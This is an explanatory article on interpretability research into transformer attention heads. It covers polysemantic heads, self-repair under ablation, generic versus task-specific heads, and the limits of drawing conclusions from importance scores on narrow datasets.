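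When the researchers tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They had seen no sign of a cutoff in the passages or the feature pairs, and they can't explain it. On individual examples, the method of feature pairs had matched a feature for "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. The feature pairs explain why the head attended in the examples examined, but a rule guessed from those examples can fail on others.

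### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered "B". Earlier work at Anthropic had traced the answer to the "B" in the prompt but had not explained why the model attended to that option over the others.

The feature pairs suggested that a fairly small group of heads had higher scores where a "correct answer" feature was active on an option, and higher still when the current position called for the answer to a multiple-choice question. To test this, the researchers weakened the feature on option B and added it to option A or C. They reported that the results supported this explanation.

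There were already signs that these heads did more. Part of the effect came from a constant bias in the query, which makes the heads attend more to correct answers in any context. Kamath and colleagues also cautioned that they label heads by their role on the prompt being studied and don't expect that to be the heads' only role. In a later update, Anthropic researchers call any head with this mechanism an answer-selection head, whatever else it does. They also describe other pairs of features that lower the same heads' attention to the right answer.

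When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on broad data, none of the passages where it attended most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. Such questions are rare in the data, so a whole head is unlikely to be devoted to them. PCA didn't help, because the head's queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

The analysis of feature pairs covered three kinds of text: a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each, when the model was about to repeat content that earlier layers had marked as relevant, the head attended to that content and copied it. But different features marked the content in each case. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one general function, or several functions that happen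 to have the same form.

To decide between these, the researchers used virtual weights, which measure how a head's weights connect features without running the model on any text. They multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights, W_K, did the same for the other features, and compared the results:

similarity(i, j) = cos(W_K · f_i, W_K · f_j)

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The closest matches to "correct answer" were other features that mark content as relevant, including many that are active outside multiple-choice questions. These features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, so other parts of the model can distinguish them. After the key weights, they point in similar directions, so a query that matches one will tend to match the rest. The same was true of the features on the query side.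 One would expect this pattern from a head with a single function. In the line-width head, by contrast, the closest matches to a year feature were all about years.

The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, but they are not convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and did not survey the head systematically. They also lack a description precise enough to check against every passage for exceptions. "Repeats whatever is relevant" is too loose, because it would fit a lot of copying, including copying for quite different reasons.

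### Answer letters in Llama and Chinchilla

*correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises doubts about the "correct answer" feature itself. It points out that the feature can't mark the correct option if the question comes after the options. A position in a transformer receives information only from earlier positions, so what the model computes at "1945" can't depend on a question that comes later.

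The post compares the two orders in Llama 3 models, using three combinations of model and question type with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. Nearly the same heads accounted for most of the direct effect on the right letter in either order, and the top heads had the same ranking. The post concludes that "correct answer" features are not the main mechanism. But a list of heads doesn't show what signals they respond to, and, as the post acknowledges, the same heads could use such a feature in one order and something else in the other. The experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 is more direct evidence that the feature matters, at least when the question comes first.

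*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a mechanism that could work in both orders. The researchers studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads, which was far larger than the models in most earlier circuit research. On exam-style questions with options A to D, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. The researchers concentrated on "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Head 40.62 had the largest direct effect of any head.

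In their account, other heads first carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, and a correct-letter head then uses it to find the matching letter. To see what the head compares, the researchers collected its queries and keys on 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and kept only the three directions with the most variance. The heads worked as well with only these directions. In these three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed toward the corner of the right answer.

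Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the corners stand for "first item in a list", "second item", and so on. A label's place in a list doesn't depend on the question, so such keys would also work if the question came last. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) supports a similar two-step process, in which models first choose among the contents of the options and then find the chosen option's symbol.

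If the guess were fully right, the three directions should work equally well with other labels. They did so only in part:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P | The three directions recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | The model did the task badly, and the heads did not seem to contribute |

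The heads therefore seem to use both the place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D. All of these prompts were still multiple-choice questions, so the study doesn't show what the heads do elsewhere. Lieberum and colleagues noted that such questions are rare in training data, and Luger and colleagues give the same reason for expecting the heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a broader function.

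### The same-set head

The third head is in the middle layers. The tokens it attends from and to are mostly places, with some people and sports teams. Its top passages suggested little else about what it does. In a passage about basketball, the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd". If it connected teams with their players, it should have done the opposite, because Jason Kidd is best known as a player for the Nets.

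Luger and colleagues then tested the head on sentences they wrote themselves. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences, each stating that five named cities are in one country when one of them is not. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name most strongly to the foreign city, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

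The head's weights explain how this happens. For each country, the researchers computed the head's query in a short phrase that names the country, and for each city its key in a similar phrase. They subtracted the averages over all countries and over all cities, then compared the directions:

| Vectors compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
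| A country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |
| A country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

The representations of "France" and "Paris" in the residual stream are somewhat similar. The head's query and key weights reverse the sign of that similarity, so "France" lowers the score of "Paris" and leaves the score of "Madrid" about the same. Because attention weights sum to one, the attention that "Paris" loses goes to other tokens, including the foreign city, "Madrid". The researchers call this same-set suppression, which describes the head better than "odd-one-out detection" because the head does nothing specific to draw attention to the foreign city.

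When the researchers went back to the natural passages knowing the rule, they still found it hard to see. Some passages had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. By comparison, once they knew about the line-width head's three behaviors, they could easily spot them in one passage after another.

One puzzling passage did fit on closer inspection. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The most influential pair of features was one for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and one for Zambia at "a". This connection could not be seen from the tokens alone, because an earlier head had written Zambian features at "a" by attending from there to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit.

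To test the explanation, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names:

| Name in place of "Ivory Coast" | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| The 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

Same-set suppression predicts the drop for Zambia and Lusaka. But it also predicts that most other African countries would attend to "a" about as much as Ivory Coast did, and the typical country's attention was far below 0.87. Something else about Ivory Coast must account for much of the attention. The roles also differ from those in the test sentences, where a country attended to the city that didn't belong. Here the country itself doesn't belong, and it attends to something that does.

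Luger and colleagues conclude that the rule describes only part of what the head does with places, and it doesn't cover the passages without places. Their account explains where the head attends, but not what it writes or which predictions it helps. Still, they would probably never have found the rule by browsing natural text. The passage about basketball gave them the idea, but they needed artificial sentences to vary one thing at a time.

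### Polysemantic heads with and without superposition

If a head such as the line-width head has three functions, it may be the wrong unit to study. The same problem is familiar from the neurons in MLPs, but Luger and colleagues point out a difference. It follows from what each can write:

neuron's output = a · w

head's output from one position = A · W_OV · x

A neuron always writes the same vector w, multiplied by its activity a. If a neuron responded to both split years and split words, later components would have to read other neurons to tell the two apart, so the information would be spread over several neurons, which is superposition. A head's output also depends on x, the vector at the position it attends to. The head can write in one direction for years and in another for words, and a later component can read either direction without reading other heads. A head can therefore be polysemantic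 without superposition, but it can also be in superposition, and the researchers have not determined whether the line-width head is.

The distinction affects what an ablation measures. If a head contains three complete functions, removing it removes all three, and its importance on broad text is their combined effect. If each function is spread over several heads, removing one head damages part of each function, and the other heads may make up for some of the loss.

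There is some evidence that heads share functions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that several heads in the same model attend to the previous token, but their OV circuits read from largely separate parts of the residual stream. Each head can read only a small part of the stream, so several heads together can pass on more information about the previous token than one could. Even head 1.1 puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so it could have other functions too.

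### Other units

Researchers have tried to replace heads with units that each have one function. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, report on several attempts at Anthropic:

| Replacement | How it works | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wider attention layer | A layer with many simple heads learns to imitate the original | A few clear heads, but messy results and trouble with training |
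| Multitoken transcoder | Each feature moves between positions by its own mix of the original heads' attention patterns | Many clear features, but no explanation of the attention patterns |
| Attention-output autoencoder | A sparse autoencoder breaks up what the layer writes | Mostly clear features, but none belongs to a fixed set of heads |
| Query-key features | Matching pairs of features rebuild a head's attention pattern | About a thousand induction features did nearly all the work, and the fit remained poor |

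Jermyn and colleagues also used the multitoken transcoder to test whether functions are spread over heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well, and the features were harder to interpret. They call this a moderate reason to believe in superposition across heads. A separate comparison suggested that some functions are also spread over layers. One autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on one layer each.

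This evidence is statistical, and nobody seems to have found a clear individual case. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example from a real language model of a behavior that makes sense only by looking at several heads together.

Another limitation of most of these methods is that each feature can write in only one direction. A head that copies has to write something different for every word, so the method splits this one function into many features. Luger and colleagues expect that a good decomposition would divide the line-width head into three units and keep the answer-selection head as one. A method with single-direction features might instead break the answer-selection head into pieces that look unrelated. The same could have happened in Kissane and colleagues' survey of GPT-2 small, which also used single-direction features. This is a further reason to think that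 their figure of over 90% polysemantic heads may be too high.

Some newer methods divide each head into smaller parts. *Beyond Components* splits a head's weights into orthogonal directions and reports independent computations within single heads, on tasks including indirect-object identification. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for small groups of directions that explain why a head attends to a token, and finds some that represent semantic categories.

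These methods are hard to judge on a language model because nobody knows in advance what the right units are. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, avoids the problem by training transformers on artificial sequences, each generated by several independent hidden processes. To predict the next token, the model has to keep a separate estimate for each process, and it stores these estimates in perpendicular directions. One might expect each process to have its own head or group of heads.

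Training doesn't have to produce this arrangement, because only the sum of the heads' outputs affects the predictions. Suppose the estimate for one process needs a contribution of 0.6 from an earlier token. One head could supply all of it, or two heads could supply 0.9 and −0.3. In the trained models, heads could specialize in one process, share a process with other heads, or contribute to several. The outcome depended on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

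So a head can be polysemantic even when its functions are independent and the model stores their results separately. The paper addresses this by calculating how much each process receives from an earlier token through all the heads together, using both their attention weights and their OV circuits. The results were interpretable even where the individual attention patterns made no sense. The sequences are much simpler than language, so the result doesn't show how often heads in language models share functions in this way. If they do, a head could have a high and accurate importance score even though there might be no good description of what it does by itself.

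## Heads that matter on almost any text

A narrow test can also miss important heads. If a head has the same useful effect on a prompt and on the contrasting prompt, it scores close to zero under patching, even if it is essential to the task and to most other text.

### Tracing a prediction back through the model

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, look for important heads without using a second prompt. They treat the model as a graph. Each node is the residual stream at one position, just after an attention layer or an MLP. Each edge is a vector that went into that node: part of a head's output, the output of an MLP, or the stream as it was before. The method works as follows:

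1. Run the model once and store all these vectors.
2. Start from the last node at the final position, which determines the prediction.
3. Calculate the importance of every edge that enters the node.
4. Keep the edges above a threshold, such as 3% of the total, and discard the others.
5. Go to the nodes where the remaining edges start, and repeat until no edges are left to follow.

A head can have several edges into one node, one for each position it attends to. If a node y is the sum of vectors z_1 to z_m, the importance of one vector depends on how close it is to the sum:

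proximity(z_j, y) = max( ‖y‖ − ‖z_j − y‖, 0 )

importance(z_j, y) = proximity(z_j, y) / Σ_k proximity(z_k, y)

The bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, −1) add up to (4, 2), which has a length of 6. Their distances from the sum are 2, 3 and 7, so their proximities are 4, 3 and 0, and their importances are 57%, 43% and 0%.

The third vector gets no credit because it points away from the sum, even though it changes the result. The method could therefore miss a head that mostly cancels what other components have written. It also measures how much a vector contributes to the stream, not how much the prediction would change without it.

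The method is fast because it needs only one run of the model. Fifty sentences from the indirect-object task took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching.

### Heads that disappear in a comparison

Ferrando and Voita applied the method to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and counted how often each head had at least one edge in the traced routes. Most of the heads in the routes belonged to the published circuit, but several outside it were active in nearly every sentence. These heads disappeared from the results when they subtracted each head's frequency on sentences with three different names.

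An example with invented numbers shows why:

| | Active in two-name sentences | Active in three-name sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic head | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| Task-specific head | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

Patching has the same effect. Suppose a generic head adds 3.0 to the logit of "Mary", and its output from a three-name sentence would add 2.9. Patching in that output lowers the logit by only 0.1. If a name mover adds 2.0 and its patched output would add 0.2, patching lowers the logit by 1.8. The name mover then looks 18 times as important, although the generic head adds more to the logit.

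Some heads in the published circuit are also generic. Its previous-token heads were important for both kinds of sentence.

The choice of contrast matters on another task too. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 32. Earlier researchers contrasted sentences like this with ones whose first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads important for the original sentences were also important for the contrast sentences. They attribute this to the model still having to rule out "00" after 1701. When they changed the ending to 00, the heads thought to compare the years became less important.

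Ferrando and Voita's method doesn't need contrasting prompts, so they could also apply it to 1,000 ordinary sentences from the web dataset C4, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Previous-token heads were nearly always the most important heads in their layers. Subword-merging heads, found in the lower layers, were among the most important in theirs. These heads bring information from the earlier pieces of a split word to the later ones, and do almost nothing at the first piece.

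The researchers then measured head importance on arithmetic, code and other languages. The most important heads for addition were among the lowest-scoring heads on C4. Averaging over web text can therefore miss specialized heads, and using a contrast can also miss generic ones.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Another way to find generic heads is to ablate each head on web text and measure how much the predictions change. A large change is good evidence that the head matters, but a small one is harder to interpret because later components can compensate for the ablated head, an effect called self-repair.

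Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this on text from the models' training distribution. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on it. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, which adds about nothing, makes ΔDE −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

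In a test of every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens from the Pile, ablating a head often lowered the logit by less than the loss of its direct effect would predict. This was true of many heads, and the same happened in GPT-2, Llama and other Pythia models. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablating these heads still caused a small but noticeable drop in the logit.

Averaging over all tokens makes a head's effect look even smaller, because each head has a sizable direct effect on only a few tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore often looked only at the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was highest. If the head above added 0.5 on 2% of tokens and nothing elsewhere, ablating it would lower the correct logit by 0.2 on those tokens, or 0.004 averaged over all tokens. With the other logits unchanged, the average loss would rise by at most 0.004. Yet the drop would be two and a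 half times as large without self-repair, and the head might decide the prediction on some tokens.

Heads 22.11 and 20.6 in Pythia-410M are self-repaired on average, but the amount varies greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensates, and the correct logit rises after the ablation. Head 20.14 has significant direct effects, but its direct effect on a token did not clearly correlate with the change in the token's logit. So adding back a fixed percentage can't correct an ablation score.

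### Where the repair comes from

Some of the repair happens without any later component responding. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and the remaining logits grow. For a head with no later components to affect, the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

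If the correct token's logit was 10, the head added 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The rescaling offsets 0.19 of the lost 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They describe the figure as only directional, because they had to limit each token's value to between 0% and 100% to get a usable average. Zero ablation can distort the scale especially strongly. Zero-ablating one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M raised the correct logit on some tokens even though the head's direct effect there was positive. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed.

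Later components account for the rest of the repair. If an MLP neuron normally cancels part of what a head writes, removing the head also removes that cancellation, which offsets part of the loss. Copy suppression causes repair in the same way. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for head 30.8 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The responsible neurons vary between texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

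A self-repaired head can have a large direct effect but a small ablation score, so its "true" importance is unclear.

Self-repair may be less of a problem for the most generic heads. Rushing and Nanda report, though only anecdotally, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. They also saw GPT-2 small's backup name movers copy names on more general text with nothing ablated, so these heads are not only backups.

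### Separating generic from task-selective heads

Researchers who want to modify a single ability need to avoid generic heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ablate random groups of heads, record the model's accuracy on a task each time, and use regression to estimate how much each head contributed. In Llama and Qwen models, zeroing as few as five heads lowered performance on the target task by up to 60% and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

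They also found "universal heads", whose removal severely harms performance on many tasks. When they kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly, so a task needs more than the heads specific to it.

Model merging raises the same issue. It combines several models, each fine-tuned for one task, by adding up the changes to their weights. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CASS*, reduce conflicts by keeping the changes only in the components most relevant to each task. They warn that choosing heads by the size of their output "can overselect generic heads". Instead, they compare each head with its own average across tasks:

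selectivity of head h for task t = (A_ht − μ_h) / μ_h

A_ht is the average size of the head's output on task t, and μ_h is the average of A_ht over all the tasks. Suppose one head has an output size of 10 on each of four tasks, and another has 4 on coding and 1, 1 and 2 on the other three. The first head's output on coding is larger, but its selectivity for coding is 0. The second head averages 2, so its selectivity for coding is 1.

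In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, many pairs of tasks shared few of their most selective 20% of heads, though coding and mathematics shared a moderate number. The selectivity score compares each task with the others, much like subtracting a contrasting template, so it depends on which tasks are in the set. It also measures only the size of the output. Li and colleagues showed that merging works better with the components they selected than with random ones, which supports the approach as a whole but doesn't test their warning about generic heads.

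Filtering out shared heads may also reveal specialization. Ferrando and Voita found heads in Llama 2 that were important for non-English text in general, but none for particular languages. *Focusing on Language* (2025) selects the top 2% of heads for each language after excluding heads that matter across languages. Deactivating a language's selected heads worsened predictions on Wikipedia text in that language more than deactivating random heads did.

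### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads bring information from far back in a long text. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, identify them by inserting the same short passage at the beginning and end of a long web document. The score is the average attention that tokens in the later copy give to the earlier one:

R_h = (1/n) · Σ_t Σ_j A_h(t, j)

Here t runs over the n tokens of the later copy, j runs over the tokens of the earlier copy, and A_h is the head's attention weight.

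In two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, few heads scored high, and most of those were in the second half of the layers. The scores varied so little between documents that Zhou and colleagues consider one document enough to classify every head. This consistency is evidence of a stable ability, but every document contained the same kind of planted repetition. Zhou and colleagues caution that the classification may be less reliable on substantially different types of text.

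A retrieval head's attention still depends on the text. At the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, it took about 8,000 tokens to account for 90% of the attention. When the model had to find one planted fact, two tokens accounted for 96.6%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the other heads need distant text. They let about 15% of heads use the whole text and restricted the rest to the first four tokens and the most recent 8,192. After brief further training, the model scored 85.49 on a benchmark with texts of 64,000 tokens, compared with 86.23 for the original model. An older method that leaves the same share of heads unrestricted, without the training, scored 85.11. The restricted heads are not needed for most long-distance retrieval, but they may still be essential for processing nearby text.

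Retrieval heads matter for more than finding facts in long documents. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports what happened when researchers masked the 50 heads with the highest retrieval scores in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Heads masked | Math problems in four languages (accuracy) | Reading comprehension in three languages (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 31.7 |
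| 50 random heads | 42.0% | 30.2 |
| 50 retrieval heads | 13.1% | 23.5 |

Masking random heads also lowered accuracy considerably on the math problems, so only part of the 47.6-point drop is specific to retrieval heads. In Swahili, random masking lowered accuracy from 48% to 14%.

### Causal head gating

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) classify heads without templates or contrasting prompts. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and adjust all the gates together to improve the model's predictions on a dataset, leaving the model's weights unchanged. If a gate is near 1, the head may be useful or may make no difference. To tell which, they fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with slight pressure toward 1 and once toward 0.

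| Role of the head | Gate with pressure toward 1 | Gate with pressure toward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

One study classified the heads in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On questions about syntax, 25.6% of heads were facilitating and 63.0% were irrelevant. On mathematics, 52.6% were facilitating and 39.0% were irrelevant. The datasets were all collections of tasks, so these figures don't show how many heads matter on web text.

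A head's role often changed when Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different random seed. Across ten seeds, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering at least once. But depending on the model, only 0.7% to 1.5% were facilitating every time on syntax, and 18.3% to 38.3% on mathematics. They conclude that a model contains several sets of heads, each sufficient for a task. A head classed as "irrelevant" can therefore be one that was unnecessary given the heads that remained, much as a head can look unimportant in an ablation when the rest of the model compensates for its removal.

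The researchers used a second version of the method to look for heads that a model needs for one form of a task but not another. They gave the model word tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, either as worked examples or as instructions. They fitted gates on five tasks to preserve one form and disable the other, then tested the gates on a sixth. When the sixth task was plurals, gates meant to preserve worked examples lowered accuracy on them only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. Gates meant to preserve instructions lowered accuracy with worked examples to 0%, but also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. So the two forms seem to use partly separate heads, but some heads that look specific to worked examples may also help the model follow instructions.

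## What importance on a narrow dataset allows one to conclude

Contexts like those in a narrow dataset may be so rare on the web that even a high importance score on them adds almost nothing to a head's average importance on web text. The score also doesn't rule out other roles for the head in other contexts. Stronger claims about a head need other kinds of evidence, and researchers disagree about how much a narrow study is worth without that evidence.

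### From the task to the web

Suppose that contexts like those in the narrow dataset make up a share p of the tokens in web text. If the researcher uses the same metric and the same replacement for the head's output throughout, the head's importance on web text is a weighted average:

I_web = p · I_task + (1 − p) · I_rest

I_task is the head's importance in the task-like contexts, and I_rest is its importance everywhere else.

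Suppose, to use invented numbers, that removing a head raises the loss by 2 nats in task-like contexts. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and a rise of 2 nats means that the probability of the right token falls to about 14% of what it was. If one token in 100,000 occurs in such a context, the task adds 0.00001 × 2 = 0.00002 nats to the head's average effect on the loss. A head whose removal raises the loss by only 0.01 nats, but on all text, has an average effect 500 times as large. An effect of 0.01 nats is realistic, since removing the direct effect of head 10.7 raised GPT-2 small's loss on OpenWebText by 0.0102.

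| Invented head | Loss increase where it helps | Share of tokens where it helps | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two names | 2 nats | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00002 nats |
| Continues rare repeated pairs | 0.2 nats | 4.3% | 0.0086 nats |
| Helps a little on all text | 0.01 nats | 100% | 0.01 nats |

The 4.3% is a real figure. In a subset of the Pile, that share of tokens completes a repeated pair that is rare overall. On each token where it helps, the head that continues such pairs helps a tenth as much as the head that chooses names, but it contributes 430 times as much to the average.

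The formula also shows how common a task must be to explain a head's importance on web text. The task's share of that importance is p · I_task / I_web. Suppose removing the head raises the loss by 2 nats on the task and by an average of 0.01 nats on web text. For the task to account for half of that average, p would have to be 1 in 400. If p were 1 in 100,000, removing the head would have to raise the loss by 500 nats in each task-like context, which is unrealistic because a model that guessed evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8 nats.

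For the indirect-object task, the best available evidence about p is one researcher's impression rather than a count. In a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, a researcher at Redwood Research estimated having skimmed between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of OpenWebText. On that basis, the researcher considered the task, in its exact formulation, fairly marginal and doubted that doing well on it matters much for the model. The value of p also depends on how closely a sentence must resemble the templates, and it is much larger if any choice between two people already mentioned counts.

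### No bound on the rest

One can rearrange the formula to find the head's importance outside the task:

I_rest = (I_web − p · I_task) / (1 − p)

This requires I_web. A researcher who knows only I_task can't rule out any value of I_rest. With p at 1 in 100,000, all three of these invented heads would get the same score on the narrow dataset:

| I_task | I_rest | I_web |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.00002 |
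| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01002 |
| 2 | −0.01 | −0.00998 |

The first head is specialized, the second is useful everywhere, and the third does more harm than good. Importance also changes sign in practice, as with head 10.7, which hurts performance on the templates but helps it on web text.

The formula divides text by context, but a head may perform one function in many contexts, or two functions at the same position. So even an exact value of I_rest would not be enough to tell whether the head performs the same function outside the task or a different one.

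### Five claims about a head

Researchers make claims of very different strength about a head after finding that it matters on a narrow dataset.

| Claim, from weak to strong | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The head matters for this behavior on these prompts | Ablation on the prompts, compared with ablation of other heads in the same layers |
| The head can perform this operation | Its weights, or an experiment that makes it attend to the right place |
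| The operation is one instance of a broader one | Prompts for which the narrow and broad descriptions predict different results |
| This is the head's main role | Broad data, with an ablation that removes everything except this function |
| The head does nothing else | A search for exceptions on every kind of text the model might receive |

A high score on a narrow dataset supports only the claim that the head matters on that dataset, under the metric and replacement activation that the researcher used. It doesn't establish that the head performs the operation it is named for, because the head may supply information to other heads that do. A head can also be capable of the operation and still score low, as a successor head would if it never attended to ordered words.

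To show that an operation is part of a broader one, a researcher needs prompts for which the two descriptions imply different behavior. Sentences that repeated both names provided this test for the S-inhibition heads, and more sentences from the original templates would not have helped. Researchers suspect that the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 performs a broader operation, but they don't yet have a description of it precise enough to test this way.

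To claim that a function is a head's main role, one needs to know how much of the head's effect on broad data that function explains. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the effect of head 10.7. Few other heads have a comparable measurement.

No sample can fully establish that a head does nothing else. If a researcher checks n randomly chosen tokens and finds no exception, the true rate q of exceptions could still be as high as the value for which such a result has a 5% chance:

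(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

A sample of 65,000 tokens, about the size of the one used for successor head 12.0, would rule out exceptions more common than about 1 in 22,000. A function that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would have a roughly even chance of not appearing in the sample. The calculation also assumes that the researcher would recognize an exception, which is difficult if the head's description is vague.

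### When the weights are not enough

The Alignment Forum discussion began with an argument that reading a head's weights doesn't avoid the need to choose a dataset, even for a one-layer transformer.

The argument uses a toy model that has to predict the last letter of four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. No earlier letter is informative by itself. After C, for example, the last letter is T in one string and F in another. Two attention heads can solve the task by attending from Q as follows:

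| String | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|
| ACQT | Attends to C, raises T | Attends to A, writes nothing |
| ADQF | Attends to D, raises F | Attends to A, writes nothing |
| BCQF | Attends to B, writes nothing | Attends to C, raises F |
| BDQT | Attends to B, writes nothing | Attends to D, raises T |

Head X's OV circuit contains the rule that C raises T, but the rule has no effect in BCQF because B draws all of the head's attention away from C. To know when head X applies its rule, one therefore has to know which letters occur together. Ablation on a narrow dataset would be just as misleading as looking only at the OV circuit. Replacing head X's output with zero changes nothing on strings that begin with B, even though the head is essential on strings that begin with A.

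A real head could similarly suggest related nouns in news articles but, in Python files, attend to keywords such as "return" and write nothing. A table of its effects on nouns would not show that it is inactive in code. This example is hypothetical, and the post that made the argument includes no measurement of how often real heads behave this way.

Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic who worked on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, replied that he sees this as competition between rules. He compared it to proteins that bind to other proteins with different affinities, where a protein with a higher affinity can block one with a lower affinity. This doesn't make a table of affinities wrong, but anyone using the table has to take the blocking into account.

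Olah then used the comparison to describe two kinds of explanation:

- A "global story" lists all the affinities and adds the rule that the stronger one wins.
- An "on-distribution story" lists which proteins block which others in practice.

The global story takes more work but can predict what happens when unfamiliar proteins meet. The on-distribution story is shorter and highlights what usually matters, but it may fail in unusual conditions. One can also derive it from the global story by adding information about which proteins occur together. The study of head 10.7 similarly combined tables computed from the weights with an ablation on OpenWebText.

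Data also helps separate useful behavior from accidents. Suppose a head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". Its weights may also make it raise "bay" after "keep … in", because it can't set each combination independently. All three rules describe the weights equally well, and one can call the last a bug only by looking at what people write. Olah accepts this use of data but warns that an explanation simplified by leaving out the bugs won't generalize to other text.

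### Arithmetic that did not survive broad data

Olah worries more about explanations that hold only on a narrow dataset than about incomplete general ones, mainly because he wants to know whether a model will behave safely on inputs unlike those researchers have tested.

He also had a bad experience with a narrow dataset in Anthropic's early days, when he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He saw patterns immediately and began to form partial explanations. When he returned to the full training data, "the story fell apart". Every component he thought he understood was doing other things, which were often its main function.

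This anecdote comes from what he calls a very casual investigation, with no published figures, and he doesn't say whether the components were attention heads or neurons. It still contrasts usefully with Ferrando and Voita's measurements in Llama 2, where the most important heads for addition were among the lowest-scoring heads on ordinary web sentences. Those heads had a low I_rest, while the components at Anthropic had a high one. Both groups would have looked equally specialized in tests that used only arithmetic.

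Olah suspects that superposition was responsible. If many circuits share the same components, a narrow dataset activates only one of those circuits. An explanation can then be accurate for every prompt in the dataset and still be wrong about the components. He considered this a much bigger problem than the gaps in his account of arithmetic.

### Wrong names and missing functions

A label may fail on new text because it misdescribes the one thing a component does, or because the component does several unrelated things. Olah illustrates the difference with a neuron in an image model. A researcher names it a golden retriever detector, then discovers that it responds to U-shaped floppy ears on several breeds. The name was wrong, but the neuron still does only one thing. If it responded to golden retrievers and also to some unrelated object, it would be polysemantic.

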